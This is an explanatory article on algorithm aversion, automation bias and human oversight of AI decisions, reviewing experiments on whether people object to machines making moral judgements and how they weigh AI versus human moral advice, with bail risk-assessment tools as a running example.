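# Algorithm aversion in moral judgement and human oversight of AI decisions

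## What do algorithm aversion and human oversight mean?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human's decision or advice to a machine's when the machine's is as good or better. Human oversight of AI means having people monitor an AI system's output and step in when something is wrong. An overseer is anyone who can accept, correct or reject that output, before or after it takes effect. Overseers presumably share other people's feelings about machines. Psychologists have found that lay people object to machines making moral decisions, but follow incorrect machine advice on some factual questions. If professional reviewers do both, they may reject sound moral judgements and accept factual errors in the same output.

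In US bail courts, for example, a judge must decide on what conditions, if any, to release a defendant before trial. Some judges have help from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a statistical tool. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from a US project on pretrial policy, the tool turns nine factors into scores for three outcomes: missing a court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. A separate grid, the release conditions matrix, converts these scores into a recommended level of release. One such grid is the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* of the Superior Court of Calaveras County, California, and the Calaveras County Probation Department. It places a defendant with a 73% chance of appearing in court and a 68% chance of staying arrest-free in Level 1. If the second figure is 55% instead, the defendant falls into Level 2.

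The 55% is a prediction, which the county can check, at least roughly, against what happened to earlier defendants with the same score. The step from 55% to Level 2 is a value judgement, because somebody had to decide how much risk of a new arrest justifies tighter conditions on a person who hasn't been convicted. Court records cannot show whether that decision was right. APPR's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* assigns it to a local policy team, which must consider statutes, local policies and available resources. The PSA keeps the prediction and the value judgement in separate documents, but a chatbot advising on the same case could easily mix them in one paragraph.

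A judge's response to a Level 2 recommendation raises three questions: who should decide, who is likely to be right, and whose answer the judge in fact follows. The judge may believe that only a human who answers to the law should restrict someone's liberty, however accurate the machine, and still accept that the score predicts missed court dates better than judges do. A judge can also believe that machines should not decide such things, doubt their accuracy, and still sign every recommendation on a busy afternoon.

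Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, draw a related distinction between machines that can do harm only by making mistakes, such as a cancer detector, and machines that have to trade one person's interests against another's, such as an algorithm for allocating kidneys. Accuracy is the main consideration for the first kind. The boundary between the two is blurry, however. Bonnefon and colleagues also recount an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, another risk tool used in US courts. COMPAS was wrong equally often about white and black defendants, but its mistakes about white defendants were more likely to be in their favour. Whether this difference is acceptable is a moral question, even though COMPAS only makes predictions, and a reviewer who checked only the overall error rate would have missed it.

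### Where the terms come from

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) popularised the phrase in *Algorithm Aversion*. Decades of evidence had shown that formulas predict better than experts (one meta-analysis of 136 studies put the average advantage at 10%), yet people often chose the human forecaster anyway. They found that people were especially likely to do this after seeing the formula make mistakes. They used "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based formula or rule, which is why studies of simple scoring models and studies of modern AI belong to the same literature, though a result about one may not hold for the other.

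Later writers used the term "algorithm aversion" more broadly. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) find that it covers three situations: the algorithm is better, nobody knows which is better, or the human is better. Preferring the human looks like a plain mistake only in the first. This matters a great deal for moral decisions, because people often disagree about what makes one answer better than another. A judge who refuses to let a grid set the terms of someone's liberty may be averse to algorithms in the broadest sense without making a mistake.

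In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) coined the title term for the opposite tendency, after finding that lay people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. They also complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, when it is about how people react after seeing an algorithm err.

The idea of automation bias comes from a separate line of research, on cockpits. It means following a machine's output without enough checking, so that its errors go unnoticed. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, divides the resulting errors into two types. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a judge sees a low score and overlooks a threat recorded in the file. In a commission error, a person acts on the machine's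 directive without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. For example, the judge imposes Level 3 although the file shows that some of the arrests belong to another man. Automation bias and algorithm appreciation can each occur without the other. Someone who prefers machine advice may still check it carefully, while someone who dislikes the machine may accept its output unchecked for lack of time.

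### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Trust, in this literature, is what people say about how dependable an advisor is, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is what people do with the advice. To measure reliance, researchers have participants answer a question, show them some advice, and let them answer again. Logg and colleagues then calculate the weight of advice:

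$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose a participant guesses that a photograph shows 100 people, sees advice of 140, and changes the guess to 120. The weight is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100), or 0.5, because the participant moved halfway to the advice. Staying at 100 gives 0 and adopting 140 gives 1. Moving past the advice to 150 gives 1.25, and moving away from it to 90 gives −0.25; Logg and colleagues reset such values to 1 and 0. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, and when the two are close, small changes in the guess shift it a lot. With advice of 102, for example, raising the guess by one person gives a weight of 0.5.

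When advice comes from one randomly chosen person, the most accurate policy is generally to average it with one's own answer, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30–35% of the way toward another person's advice, so a weight of 0.3 on a machine's advice is no evidence of algorithm aversion. Experiments in which participants choose between their own answer and a machine's have the same problem, because those who keep their own answer may be overconfident rather than distrustful of machines. Logg and colleagues add that the weight of advice shows when people endorse an advisor but fail to act on the advice, which a choice of advisor would not show.

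The formula also works only with numerical answers. Many moral questions have yes-or-no answers, so researchers must instead count how many people change their minds or measure movement along a rating scale.

A fair comparison between a machine and a human requires both to give the same advice, so source-label experiments attribute identical content to a human for some participants and to an AI for others. If researchers assign the labels at random and the two groups' responses differ by more than chance would explain, that is strong evidence that the label caused the difference. It does not show which group responded correctly. Someone with good reason to think that algorithms count crowds better than strangers do should give the algorithm more weight, and researchers can only tell whether that weight was excessive by checking responses against the true answers over many questions. Results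 also depend on what participants picture when they read the label. "Another participant" and an average of 275 participants are both human sources, but people may reasonably trust them differently, which is partly why Logg and colleagues varied their wording between experiments. Participants who see only a label also know much less about the AI than a reviewer who has learned a system's style and typical errors over months.

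Permissibility ratings deal with who should decide. A participant reads about a decision, for instance whether to grant parole, and rates how acceptable it is for a particular agent to make it at all. Comparing the ratings for a human and a computer shows how strongly people object to the computer, and in which areas of life. It does not show why. One participant may expect the computer to be inaccurate, while another wants somebody to hold responsible. A third may doubt that a thing without feelings can understand what is at stake. (Psychologists use the term mind perception for how far people see something as able to think and plan, which they call agency, and to feel, which they call experience.)

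Permissibility ratings also do not predict what people do with advice. A machine that advises a judge leaves the decision with the judge, so a person can consistently say that machines should not make moral decisions and still take a machine's advice. This may explain some of the apparent inconsistency between what people say and what they do in this field.

### What overseers do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it. It counts both catching inaccurate outputs and making judgements about justice and fairness as oversight, so a single overseer may have to check both facts and values.

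Overseers do this in several ways. The most direct is to approve each decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approver to a gate because nothing takes effect until that person acts. One of their examples is a judge with a risk score. An overseer can instead monitor a system that runs by itself, like an operator who watches warehouse robots on a dashboard and can interrupt them. Baum and Laux compare this person to a switch. Hesitating therefore delays sound decisions when the overseer must approve them, but lets faulty ones through when the overseer only monitors the system.

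Auditors look at logs or samples after decisions have been made. Their findings change later decisions but usually come too late to help the people in the sample. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approvers under time pressure start to rubber-stamp decisions, monitors become less attentive, and those who review only aggregate performance are late to notice harm to individuals.

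People also rate outputs so that developers can train a model on the ratings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, count this as one of three traditions behind the phrase "human in the loop", along with preventing accidents in aviation and authorising the use of weapons. Ordinary users of AI agents now have all three roles. They are supposed to catch an agent's mistakes, approve its actions and, often without thinking about it, supply feedback for the next version. A rater's bias can therefore affect many outputs besides the one being rated.

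Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for people who stand outside the decision process and are prepared to correct it, so someone who approves decisions without thinking does not qualify. The broader usage, which includes every approver, suits a question about psychology better, because thoughtless approval is one of the things to explain.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system. They must also be in a position to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. The article has no provision about relying on a system too little. These duties do not yet apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and the courts. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*,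 a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for those uses.

### Utilitarian and deontological judgement

Experiments on moral advice rely heavily on the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the bystander stands above the track beside a large man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path.

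Utilitarian judgement is based on total consequences. One death is better than five, so the bystander should act in both versions. Deontological judgement is based on duties and rules that hold even when breaking them would do more good. A rule against using a person as a mere means forbids the push, because the plan works only if the trolley hits the man. The same rule may well permit the lever, since the five would survive even if the side track were empty. Most people accept the lever and reject the push, so approval of the push is a much better sign of utilitarian judgement than approval of the lever, which reveals little about how somebody reasons.

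People who review AI output rarely face trolley problems. Bonnefon and colleagues explain that psychologists have concentrated on dilemmas about who gets a scarce resource, such as safety on the road, partly because broad principles like dignity and privacy are hard to quantify. But ordinary institutions make both utilitarian and deontological judgements. A county makes a utilitarian judgement when it sets its release levels by weighing expected crimes against the burden on defendants. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* contains a deontological rule that a matrix should never recommend detention, whatever the scores, because the state may not jail people before trial without robust due process.

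### The hypothesis

People's objection to machines making moral judgements and their deference to machines on facts suggest the hypothesis that reviewers of AI output are too strict on moral content and too lax on factual content. On this hypothesis, the Calaveras judge would dispute Level 2 but accept the 55% without question. Reviewers would raise too many false alarms (rejecting sound output) on moral content and commit too many misses (accepting faulty output) on factual content.

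Strictness alone would not show that reviewers are miscalibrated, because a reviewer who usually rejects an AI system's moral advice is doing the job well if that advice is usually poor. Reviewers are miscalibrated if how readily they accept outputs does not match how often those outputs are acceptable. Researchers can often look up the answer for factual content, but for moral content they first need a defensible standard of what is acceptable, and few experiments include one. Most participants are also lay people reading short scenarios with nobody's liberty at stake, so applying their answers to judges or professional AI reviewers is an inference. The claim that reviewers are too strict also assumes that people who say machines should not make moral decisions will reject a machine's moral advice when they get it. If they take the advice anyway, the claim fails.

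## Do people object to machines making moral decisions?

People in experiments generally object to a machine making a life-or-death decision, even after reading that the decision turned out well. They object much less when the machine only advises a human who decides. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) provides the main evidence, from nine studies in which online participants in the US and Canada read a short scenario and answered questions about it.

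In most of the studies, each participant read about one decider, either a machine or a human, and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were that it is appropriate for this decider to make these decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. Bigman and Gray reversed the last score and averaged all three into a permissibility rating, so answers of 2, 2 and 4 gave a rating of 2. The average cannot show whether a participant would ban the machine or simply prefer a human.

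| Decision | What participants read about the result | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving decisions (Study 1) | Nothing | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole (Study 2) | Nothing | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Risky surgery on a child (Study 3) | The child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist (Study 4) | The terrorist survives, four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist (Study 5) | Success for half, failure for half | 1.90 | 3.53 |
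| Risky surgery on a child (Study 6) | The child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| Risky surgery on a child (Study 9) | Only the decider's success rate | 2.49 | 2.94 |

Participants rated the human higher every time, but the margins varied widely. In the driving study, a random participant rating the human would give a higher score than a random participant rating the machine roughly 87% of the time. For the successful surgery, the figure is about 67%, where 50% would mean no difference.

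The parole result may partly reflect how the study described the decision-makers and the task. Participants read either about CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions, or about a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. They also read that the convict's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony matter to parole. Anyone might conclude from this that the committee was better equipped to decide, whatever they thought of machines in general.

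Participants in the driving and parole studies could also have expected the machine to make worse decisions, or just different ones. (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports one such expected difference.) Bigman and Gray therefore fixed both the decision and its outcome in the next four studies. In the surgery scenario, a car has hit a boy called Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. Even when Jason recovered completely, participants rated HealthComp 0.72 points below Dr Jones. In the drone study, success raised the ratings of both deciders but left the gap between them about the same.

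This only partly rules out worries about accuracy. The three statements are about "these decisions" in general, and one success is weak evidence about the next hundred operations. A participant could reasonably think that HealthComp got lucky. Outcomes clearly mattered to people too, since a machine that saved Jason got about the same rating (2.71) as a doctor who failed to save him (2.81). This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate studies with slightly different wording.

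### Does the machine's lack of a mind explain the objection?

Bigman and Gray's explanation is mind perception. They asked participants to rate the decider's agency (whether it could plan, for instance) and its experience (whether it could feel pain). Machines typically got middling scores for agency and close to the minimum for experience. The researchers then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one difference between two groups runs through another. The clearest example is a repeat of the first drone study, because its scenario no longer mentioned that the computer lacked compassion. It works like this:

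1. Find the gap in permissibility. A human officer, Colonel Jones, scored 2.77 and CompNet 1.65, a gap of 1.12 points.
2. Find the gaps in perceived mind. The colonel led by 1.14 points on agency (3.53 against 2.39) and by 1.97 on experience (3.05 against 1.08).
3. Estimate how permissibility changes with each kind of mind, holding the other kind and the decider constant. One extra point of agency went with about 0.37 points of permissibility, so the agency gap accounts for about 0.42 points. The same calculation gives 0.54 for experience.
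4. Subtract both from the total. That leaves 0.16 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

(The published coefficients are half as large because Bigman and Gray coded the machine as 1 and the human as −1.) These estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for experience runs from 0.12 to 0.96 points, or from a tenth of the gap to most of it.

Perceived mind accounted for the whole gap in the first two drone samples and in the failed surgery, but only part of it in the parole study and in the drone study with two outcomes. When the surgery succeeded, agency helped to explain the gap, but experience did not reliably do so. The evidence that people object because machines can't feel is therefore weaker than the evidence that they object because machines can't properly think.

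Mediation analysis cannot establish either as a cause. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned participants to a human or a machine, so the decider's identity caused the differences in both permissibility and perceived mind. But they did not randomly assign perceptions of mind, so step 3 relies on a correlation. Someone who hates the idea of a computer launching missiles may rate it lower on everything, including its ability to think. There is a hint of this in the data. Participants credited the deciders with more mind when the missile hit the terrorist (2.89) than when it killed children (2.56), although a successful strike is not evidence that the decider can feel pain.

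A further problem is that almost everyone gave the machines the lowest possible score for experience, so hardly any machines in the data seemed to feel. The estimate in step 3 must therefore come mainly from differences in how people saw the human, and applying it to machines is an extrapolation.

A better test is to change the perceived mind directly, and Bigman and Gray did this twice. In an extra study with 485 participants, they described Colonel Jones as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. People found his decision more permissible when he had high rather than low agency (3.27 against 2.71) and high rather than low experience (3.24 against 2.76). This is good evidence that perceived mind affects who people think should decide, at least among humans. If the two effects simply add up, they come to about one point. CompNet trailed the colonel by 1.63 points in the study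 on which this one was modelled, so something else may be going on as well. (Then again, even a cold and thoughtless colonel probably seems to have more of a mind than a computer.)

The other attempt, Study 8, varied how the machine presented itself. Some participants heard HealthComp speak in an expressive voice and say it could feel emotions, while others heard it say in a flat computer voice that it had none. Permissibility ratings were 2.43 for the emotional version and 2.29 for the flat one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

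This is weak evidence against the idea that machines would be acceptable if they had feelings, because participants mostly didn't believe the machine's claim to have emotions. They rated the emotional HealthComp's capacity for experience at 1.95 out of 5, compared with about 4 for Dr Jones in the other surgery studies. In Bigman and Gray's analysis, the increase in perceived mind was associated with higher permissibility, but some other effect of the emotional voice cancelled most of this out. They suggest, plausibly, that people found it creepy, but they did not measure creepiness. They call the support for their idea mixed.

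### Does it matter how good the machine is?

Except for Study 9, these studies cannot show algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because participants never learned how good either decider was.

In one version, participants chose between Dr Jones and HealthComp for Jason's case. When both had a 75% success rate, only 7% chose the machine. This shows which option most people preferred but very little about how strongly, since anyone who leaned even slightly towards the doctor would pick him. When HealthComp's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the machine. The other 28% objected to the machine strongly enough to choose the doctor despite 20 more failures in every hundred decisions.

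In the other version, each participant rated a single decider with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. Expertise had no detectable effect. The 95% machine scored 2.63 and the 75% doctor 2.94, a difference just short of statistical significance. Every participant had read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, so those rating the 95% machine could have compared it with the average doctor, but they apparently made little use of that information.

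The doctor's rating didn't rise with his success rate either. This suggests that the permissibility scale hardly reflects competence, at least when people consider one decider at a time. Participants may have taken "is it appropriate?" to be a question about who is entitled to decide, in which case a success rate would be irrelevant. Low permissibility ratings would then be poor evidence that people expect machines to get moral questions wrong.

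Professional reviewers of AI output usually see one answer, without a human's answer or track record beside it. That situation is closer to the version in which expertise made no difference. We can only guess whether professionals would respond as these participants did, because the participants weren't reviewing anything.

A larger gap in the evidence, which Bigman and Gray acknowledge, is that they never tested whether the aversion is specific to morality. They had no scenario in which a machine made an equally important decision with little moral content, such as where to drill for water, and people might have objected to that too. All their main scenarios also involved grave decisions about strangers, and they note that people might be more or less averse if their own child were having surgery.

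### Advising, acting and enforcing rules

In Study 7, which matters most for oversight, 100 participants chose who should decide about Jason's surgery. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones, and 64 chose Dr Jones with advice from HealthComp. So 96 wanted a human to make the final decision, and 68 wanted the machine to decide or advise.

Bigman and Gray rightly advise caution about this study. It was small, and the doctor advised by a machine was an obvious compromise between the other two options. Participants could not choose a doctor advised by a second doctor, so some of the 64 may simply have liked the idea of a second opinion. They also did not learn how the doctor would use the advice, so the arrangement most of them chose could include a doctor who approved every recommendation without reading it.

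People may be alarmed mainly by a machine's autonomy. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,702 participants, describing an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient did more to make people see a mind in it, while describing it as autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. The researchers did not ask who should make moral decisions. But if autonomy is the main worry, people should object much less when a doctor makes the final decision, and only slightly less when HealthComp has an emotional voice. Bigman and Gray found roughly this pattern.

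*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) varies the machine's role directly. The study recruited 121 people in the US and UK and measured their values with a questionnaire. Each person read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. They then considered six new tasks, including apologising to someone, screening job candidates and moderating content. For each, they said which chatbot, if any, they would consult, and which they would allow to act for them. They chose no chatbot in 12% of cases when asked which they would consult, and in 38% when asked which they would allow to act.

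Since the tasks were the same, the difference of 26 percentage points is good evidence that the chatbot's role itself matters. The refusal rate for letting a chatbot draft a message for review fell in between, at 27%, but Park and colleagues used different situations for drafting, so that figure is less comparable. People refused to let a chatbot act about as often in personal matters (37%) as in tasks affecting other people (40%).

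Participants would let a chatbot act for them in 62% of cases, whereas only 4% of people in the surgery study wanted HealthComp to decide alone. These figures don't show that attitudes changed between 2018 and 2026. A clumsy apology is much less serious than a child's death, and Park and colleagues offered no human expert as an alternative. They had also built the chatbots around each participant's values, and all the choices were hypothetical.

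Participants were also willing to consult a chatbot that disagreed with them. The first of three chatbots recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, and gave reasons based on those values. The second gave reasons from the same values but recommended the opposite option. The third recommended the favoured option for reasons the participant cared less about. When asked which they would consult on a similar dilemma, participants picked the second most often (40%, against 31% for the first and 29% for the third). This preference disappeared when they chose chatbots for the new tasks. Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do, so some of the "opposite" recommendations may have been what the participant wanted to hear. Still, the result suggests that people don't always reject moral advice from a machine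 when it goes against their own values.

A machine can also check conduct against rules that humans have already made. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) calls this moral compliance and distinguishes it from moral decision-making, which is deciding what the rules should be. In the Calaveras example, a computer that reads two scores and looks up Level 2 in the grid is checking compliance, while choosing where Level 2 begins is moral decision-making.

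In their first four studies, participants read about a company that had put either an AI or a human in charge of checking its ethical standards. They were a little more willing to buy from the company when it used the AI. For athletic shoes, the average was 4.88 with the AI and 4.53 with the human on a 7-point scale. The difference was larger for a bank, at 5.24 against 4.21, but that measure also included how appropriate participants found the arrangement. Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see AI as having no ulterior motives. Participants in the bank study did attribute fewer such motives to the AI, but this is mediation evidence, which has the weaknesses already described.

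The scenarios also gave the human an obvious reason to cheat. Participants read that money was at stake and, in several of the studies, that executives' pay depended on profits. But a direct test did not support the idea that this motive explains the AI's advantage. The researchers told some participants that the AI or the human had previously put profit ahead of ethics, expecting this to remove the advantage. Participants became less willing to buy in both cases, but the AI kept the same small lead of about 0.3 points.

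Their last study is more informative, because it compared the two roles. On a scale from 0 (a human would produce more ethical outcomes) to 100 (an AI would), 302 participants averaged 46.9 for compliance and 34.5 for moral decision-making. People were close to evenly split on who should enforce existing rules, but clearly favoured the human for writing them. Participants' explanations fit this pattern, since about half of those asked about decision-making said that moral questions need a human touch, compared with a third of those asked about compliance. It is fair to conclude from the study that people accept AI for compliance, but not that they prefer it.

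The roles will often be hard to separate in practice. For example, a rule against "unfair treatment of workers" leaves much of the moral decision to whoever applies it. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that compliance can require discretion when rules are ambiguous or conflict.

### Do people just want to stay in control?

One reply is that people object to handing over control, rather than to machines in particular. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested this in three experiments with about 210 participants each. They showed participants an algorithm and a human expert side by side. Each either made the decision or left the final say to the participant, and each offered either a good or a poor result. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

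For investments, the result was an expected profit of either 21% or 3%. Profit explained 20–25% of the variation in people's preferences, while control explained only 1–2%. When Schaap and Bosse repeated the experiment with a real £1 to invest, control had no detectable effect. People did not prefer the human overall in either experiment.

In the dating scenario, by contrast, control mattered more than the result, which here was the accuracy of the match (95% or 75%). Participants clearly preferred an algorithm that left them the final say to a human matchmaker who did not (5.55 on the scale), and they clearly preferred the human when only the human offered control (2.22). With equal control, they leaned slightly towards the human (about 3.1). Control therefore mattered much more than whether the decider was a machine, and people disliked losing it to a human too. Schaap and Bosse conclude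 that "algorithm aversion" is a misleading name for a general tendency, because people mostly weigh costs and benefits when they have full information about both options. This agrees with Study 9, where most people chose the machine once they saw its better record alongside the doctor's.

However, none of these experiments involved a moral dilemma, and the explanation doesn't transfer easily to Bigman and Gray's scenarios, because their participants had no control to lose. Someone else would decide either way, and people still preferred a doctor, a colonel or a parole committee to the machine. The explanation works there only if people want some human to be in control, whoever that is. Study 7 fits that explanation, but it fits the others equally well, because someone who wants a decider with feelings, or a person to blame if Jason dies, would also want the doctor to have the last word. An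 experimenter could begin to separate these explanations by always giving the doctor the final say and varying whether he examines the case or just signs, but none of these studies did this.

The uncertainty matters less for overseers than it might seem, because they keep the final say, and most participants accepted a machine's involvement on that condition. But 32 people in Study 7 did not want the doctor to get any advice from the machine, which is the best reason in these studies to expect reviewers to be too strict with moral advice. If reviewers like them are common, they will probably resist some sound moral advice more than they should.

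## Do people hold machines to different moral standards?

People trust the same moral advice less when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a human. Experiments disagree on whether people also want machines to follow different moral rules. In oversight, a reviewer who trusts the machine less may check its advice more closely and then approve it, but one who thinks machines should follow different rules will reject some advice they would have accepted from a colleague.

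### The same advice from a human and from an AI

Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 participants in the UK, and registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. In the first study, 1,008 participants read about moral advisors, who were human experts for some participants and AI systems for the rest. It worked like this:

1. Participants read a dilemma and rated what the person in it should do.
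2. An advisor recommended an option and gave a reason. Utilitarian advisors said that killing one person would have better consequences overall. Non-utilitarian advisors said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.
3. Participants rated the advisor's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. They also rated how willing they would be to trust the advisor on other issues, how much they would blame somebody who followed the advice, and whether they expected to agree with the advisor next time.
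4. They then read a second dilemma, with a new advisor who took the opposite moral approach. Anyone who had started with an AI advisor got another AI.

In one of the two dilemmas, as in the footbridge case, a death was the means of saving others. For example, a man could smother a crying baby so that soldiers wouldn't find the people hiding with him. In the other, as in the lever case, the death was a side effect. For example, a woman could redirect poisonous gas from a room of six patients into a room with one soldier. About 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice when the death was a side effect, compared with 42% when it was the means.

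Participants trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones, were less willing to trust them on other issues, and would blame people more for following their advice. The differences were modest. Based on the published test statistics, a random participant from the human-advisor group would give a higher average trust rating than one from the AI-advisor group about 61% of the time. For blame, the participant from the AI-advisor group would give the higher rating about 57% of the time. Trust ratings for the AI advisors also tended to be above the middle of the scale, so "distrust" is a strong word for what participants felt.

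Expertise may also explain some of the gap. Participants read that the human experts drew on extensive training, while the AI advisors drew on the latest advances in machine learning. An untrained human might not have had an advantage over the AI.

If people wanted machines to follow different rules, the gap in trust between human and AI advisors should have depended on what the advisor recommended. It didn't reliably do so, although the result was close to significance (p = 0.059). Utilitarian advisors, human or AI, lost trust when a death was the means of saving others. Participants also trusted advisors much more when they agreed with them, but they still trusted AI advisors less after Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement. People therefore seem to trust moral advice from machines less in general.

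Participants were also more inclined to treat agreement with an AI's advice as a fluke, whereas they took agreement with a human's advice as a sign that they would agree next time. The evidence for this difference was weak in the first study (p = 0.031) and stronger in the second (p < 0.001). A reviewer who thinks this way would be slow to relax their scrutiny after seeing an AI system give good moral advice. But participants saw only one answer from each advisor, and a professional who had seen thousands might learn from the system's record.

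### What people expect a machine to recommend

In their second study, with 1,030 participants, Myers and Everett replaced the side-effect dilemmas with choices about helping. In one, a man can donate to a malaria charity abroad or help to buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Participants again trusted the AI advisors less. Their ratings of how surprising the advice was showed that they expected AI to be more utilitarian than humans.

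This expectation may lead people to judge machines a little more leniently. Among participants who judged advice on killing as a means, recommending the killing reduced trust in human advisors more than trust in AI advisors, after the adjustment for agreement (p = 0.019). People may be less shocked when a machine recommends it.

The last study, with 377 participants, tested the expectation more directly. A gunman tells James that a bomb will kill his five colleagues unless he kills another colleague at random. In one variation, James becomes Julie, which should make no moral difference. In another, the bomb threatens about 1,000 people, which arguably should. Participants saw the answers of four unlabelled advisors:

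- One always recommended the killing.
- One never did.
- One recommended it only when 1,000 lives were at stake.
- One recommended it only when Julie had to do it.

When participants were asked which advisor was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% picked the one who always recommended killing, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. An earlier version with 189 participants did not include that advisor, and people thought the erratic one was most likely to be the AI.

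Participants placed the most trust in the advisor who never recommended killing and the least in the erratic one. Myers and Everett conclude that people prefer consistent advisors even to those who change their minds for good reasons. Their data only partly support this, because the advisor who always recommended killing was also consistent but did not get reliably more trust than the one who responded to the 1,000 lives (p = 0.125).

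In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) found that consumers think algorithms are more likely than humans to maximise some measured outcome. Consumers dislike this way of making moral trade-offs, and therefore disapprove of algorithms making them. Chicago Booth, in its summary of the research, contrasts navigating to a destination with prioritising patients for treatment, and suggests that organisations consider giving a human the final say when a decision has a clear moral impact.

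This explanation differs from Bigman and Gray's, which was that machines lack a complete mind. If Dietvorst and Bartels are right, people should object much less to a machine that reasons from duties. Myers and Everett's first study suggests that their explanation is incomplete, because the AI discount did not reliably depend on whether the advisor appealed to consequences or to a duty not to kill.

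### Do people want machines to follow different rules?

Kneer and Viehoff (2025) use the term "value fork" for cases where people judge the same act differently depending on whether a human or an AI does it. The term applies only if people's views of which acts are right, or deserve blame, change when a machine does them. Predicting that machines will be utilitarian doesn't count, because someone can predict that a machine will sacrifice one person to save five and still think that it shouldn't.

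Early experiments seemed to show that people do. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* that Malle and colleagues' (2015) participants found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. They also blamed the human much more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot about equally for both.

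In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz followed this up with three experiments. A runaway train is about to kill four miners. A repairman, a robot or an AI can save them, but doing so would kill a fifth miner. Participants read what the agent did and used a slider to rate how much blame it deserved. The table shows how much more blame they gave for acting than for doing nothing, so a negative number means they gave more blame for doing nothing.

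| Experiment | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1: pictures, neutral wording | +20.1 | −7.4 |
| 2: pictures | +18.1 | +13.4 |
| 3: text only | +30.7 | 0 |
| 3: one picture | +17.7 | −5.1 |

The human column is fairly steady, but the robot column varies. The second experiment was the largest, with 941 participants, and did not replicate the first. Even in the first, the difference between human and robot disappeared when the text said that the agent directed the train "toward the single miner" instead of onto the side rail. The third experiment gives only weak support. Its published p-value for the text-only version is 0.031, but that matches a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.06. For the version with a picture, in which the robot looks mechanical, p was 0.08.

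For two more reasons, these experiments are a poor basis for claims about people who review AI decisions. First, participants treated only the mechanical-looking robot differently from the human. When the picture showed a humanoid robot, or when the agent was a stationary "AI", they distributed blame much as they did for the human. Most reviewers deal with software, so the AI is the closest match to their situation. Second, about a third of participants in the first two experiments said that artificial agents weren't proper targets of blame at all, and such people often set the blame slider to zero. A low rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone approves of what the robot did, because they may be rejecting the question.

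Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern when they gave 195 undergraduates the lever dilemma, with either a railway worker or an AI program in charge. The students blamed the AI more than the worker (44 against 32 on a 100-point scale) and rated its behaviour as less moral (53 against 62), whether or not it diverted the trolley. Their ratings of how permissible or wrong the behaviour was did not differ. Since neither choice would have spared the AI the extra blame, that blame is hard to interpret as a wish for it to choose differently. The students may just have disliked seeing an AI in charge.

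In the footbridge dilemma, 194 other students judged pushing the man as much less moral than leaving him alone (38 against 64), and it made no detectable difference whether a person or a machine did it. A third experiment with both dilemmas gave the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Komatsu and colleagues, who found no difference in how wrong people judged the actions of humans and robots to be.

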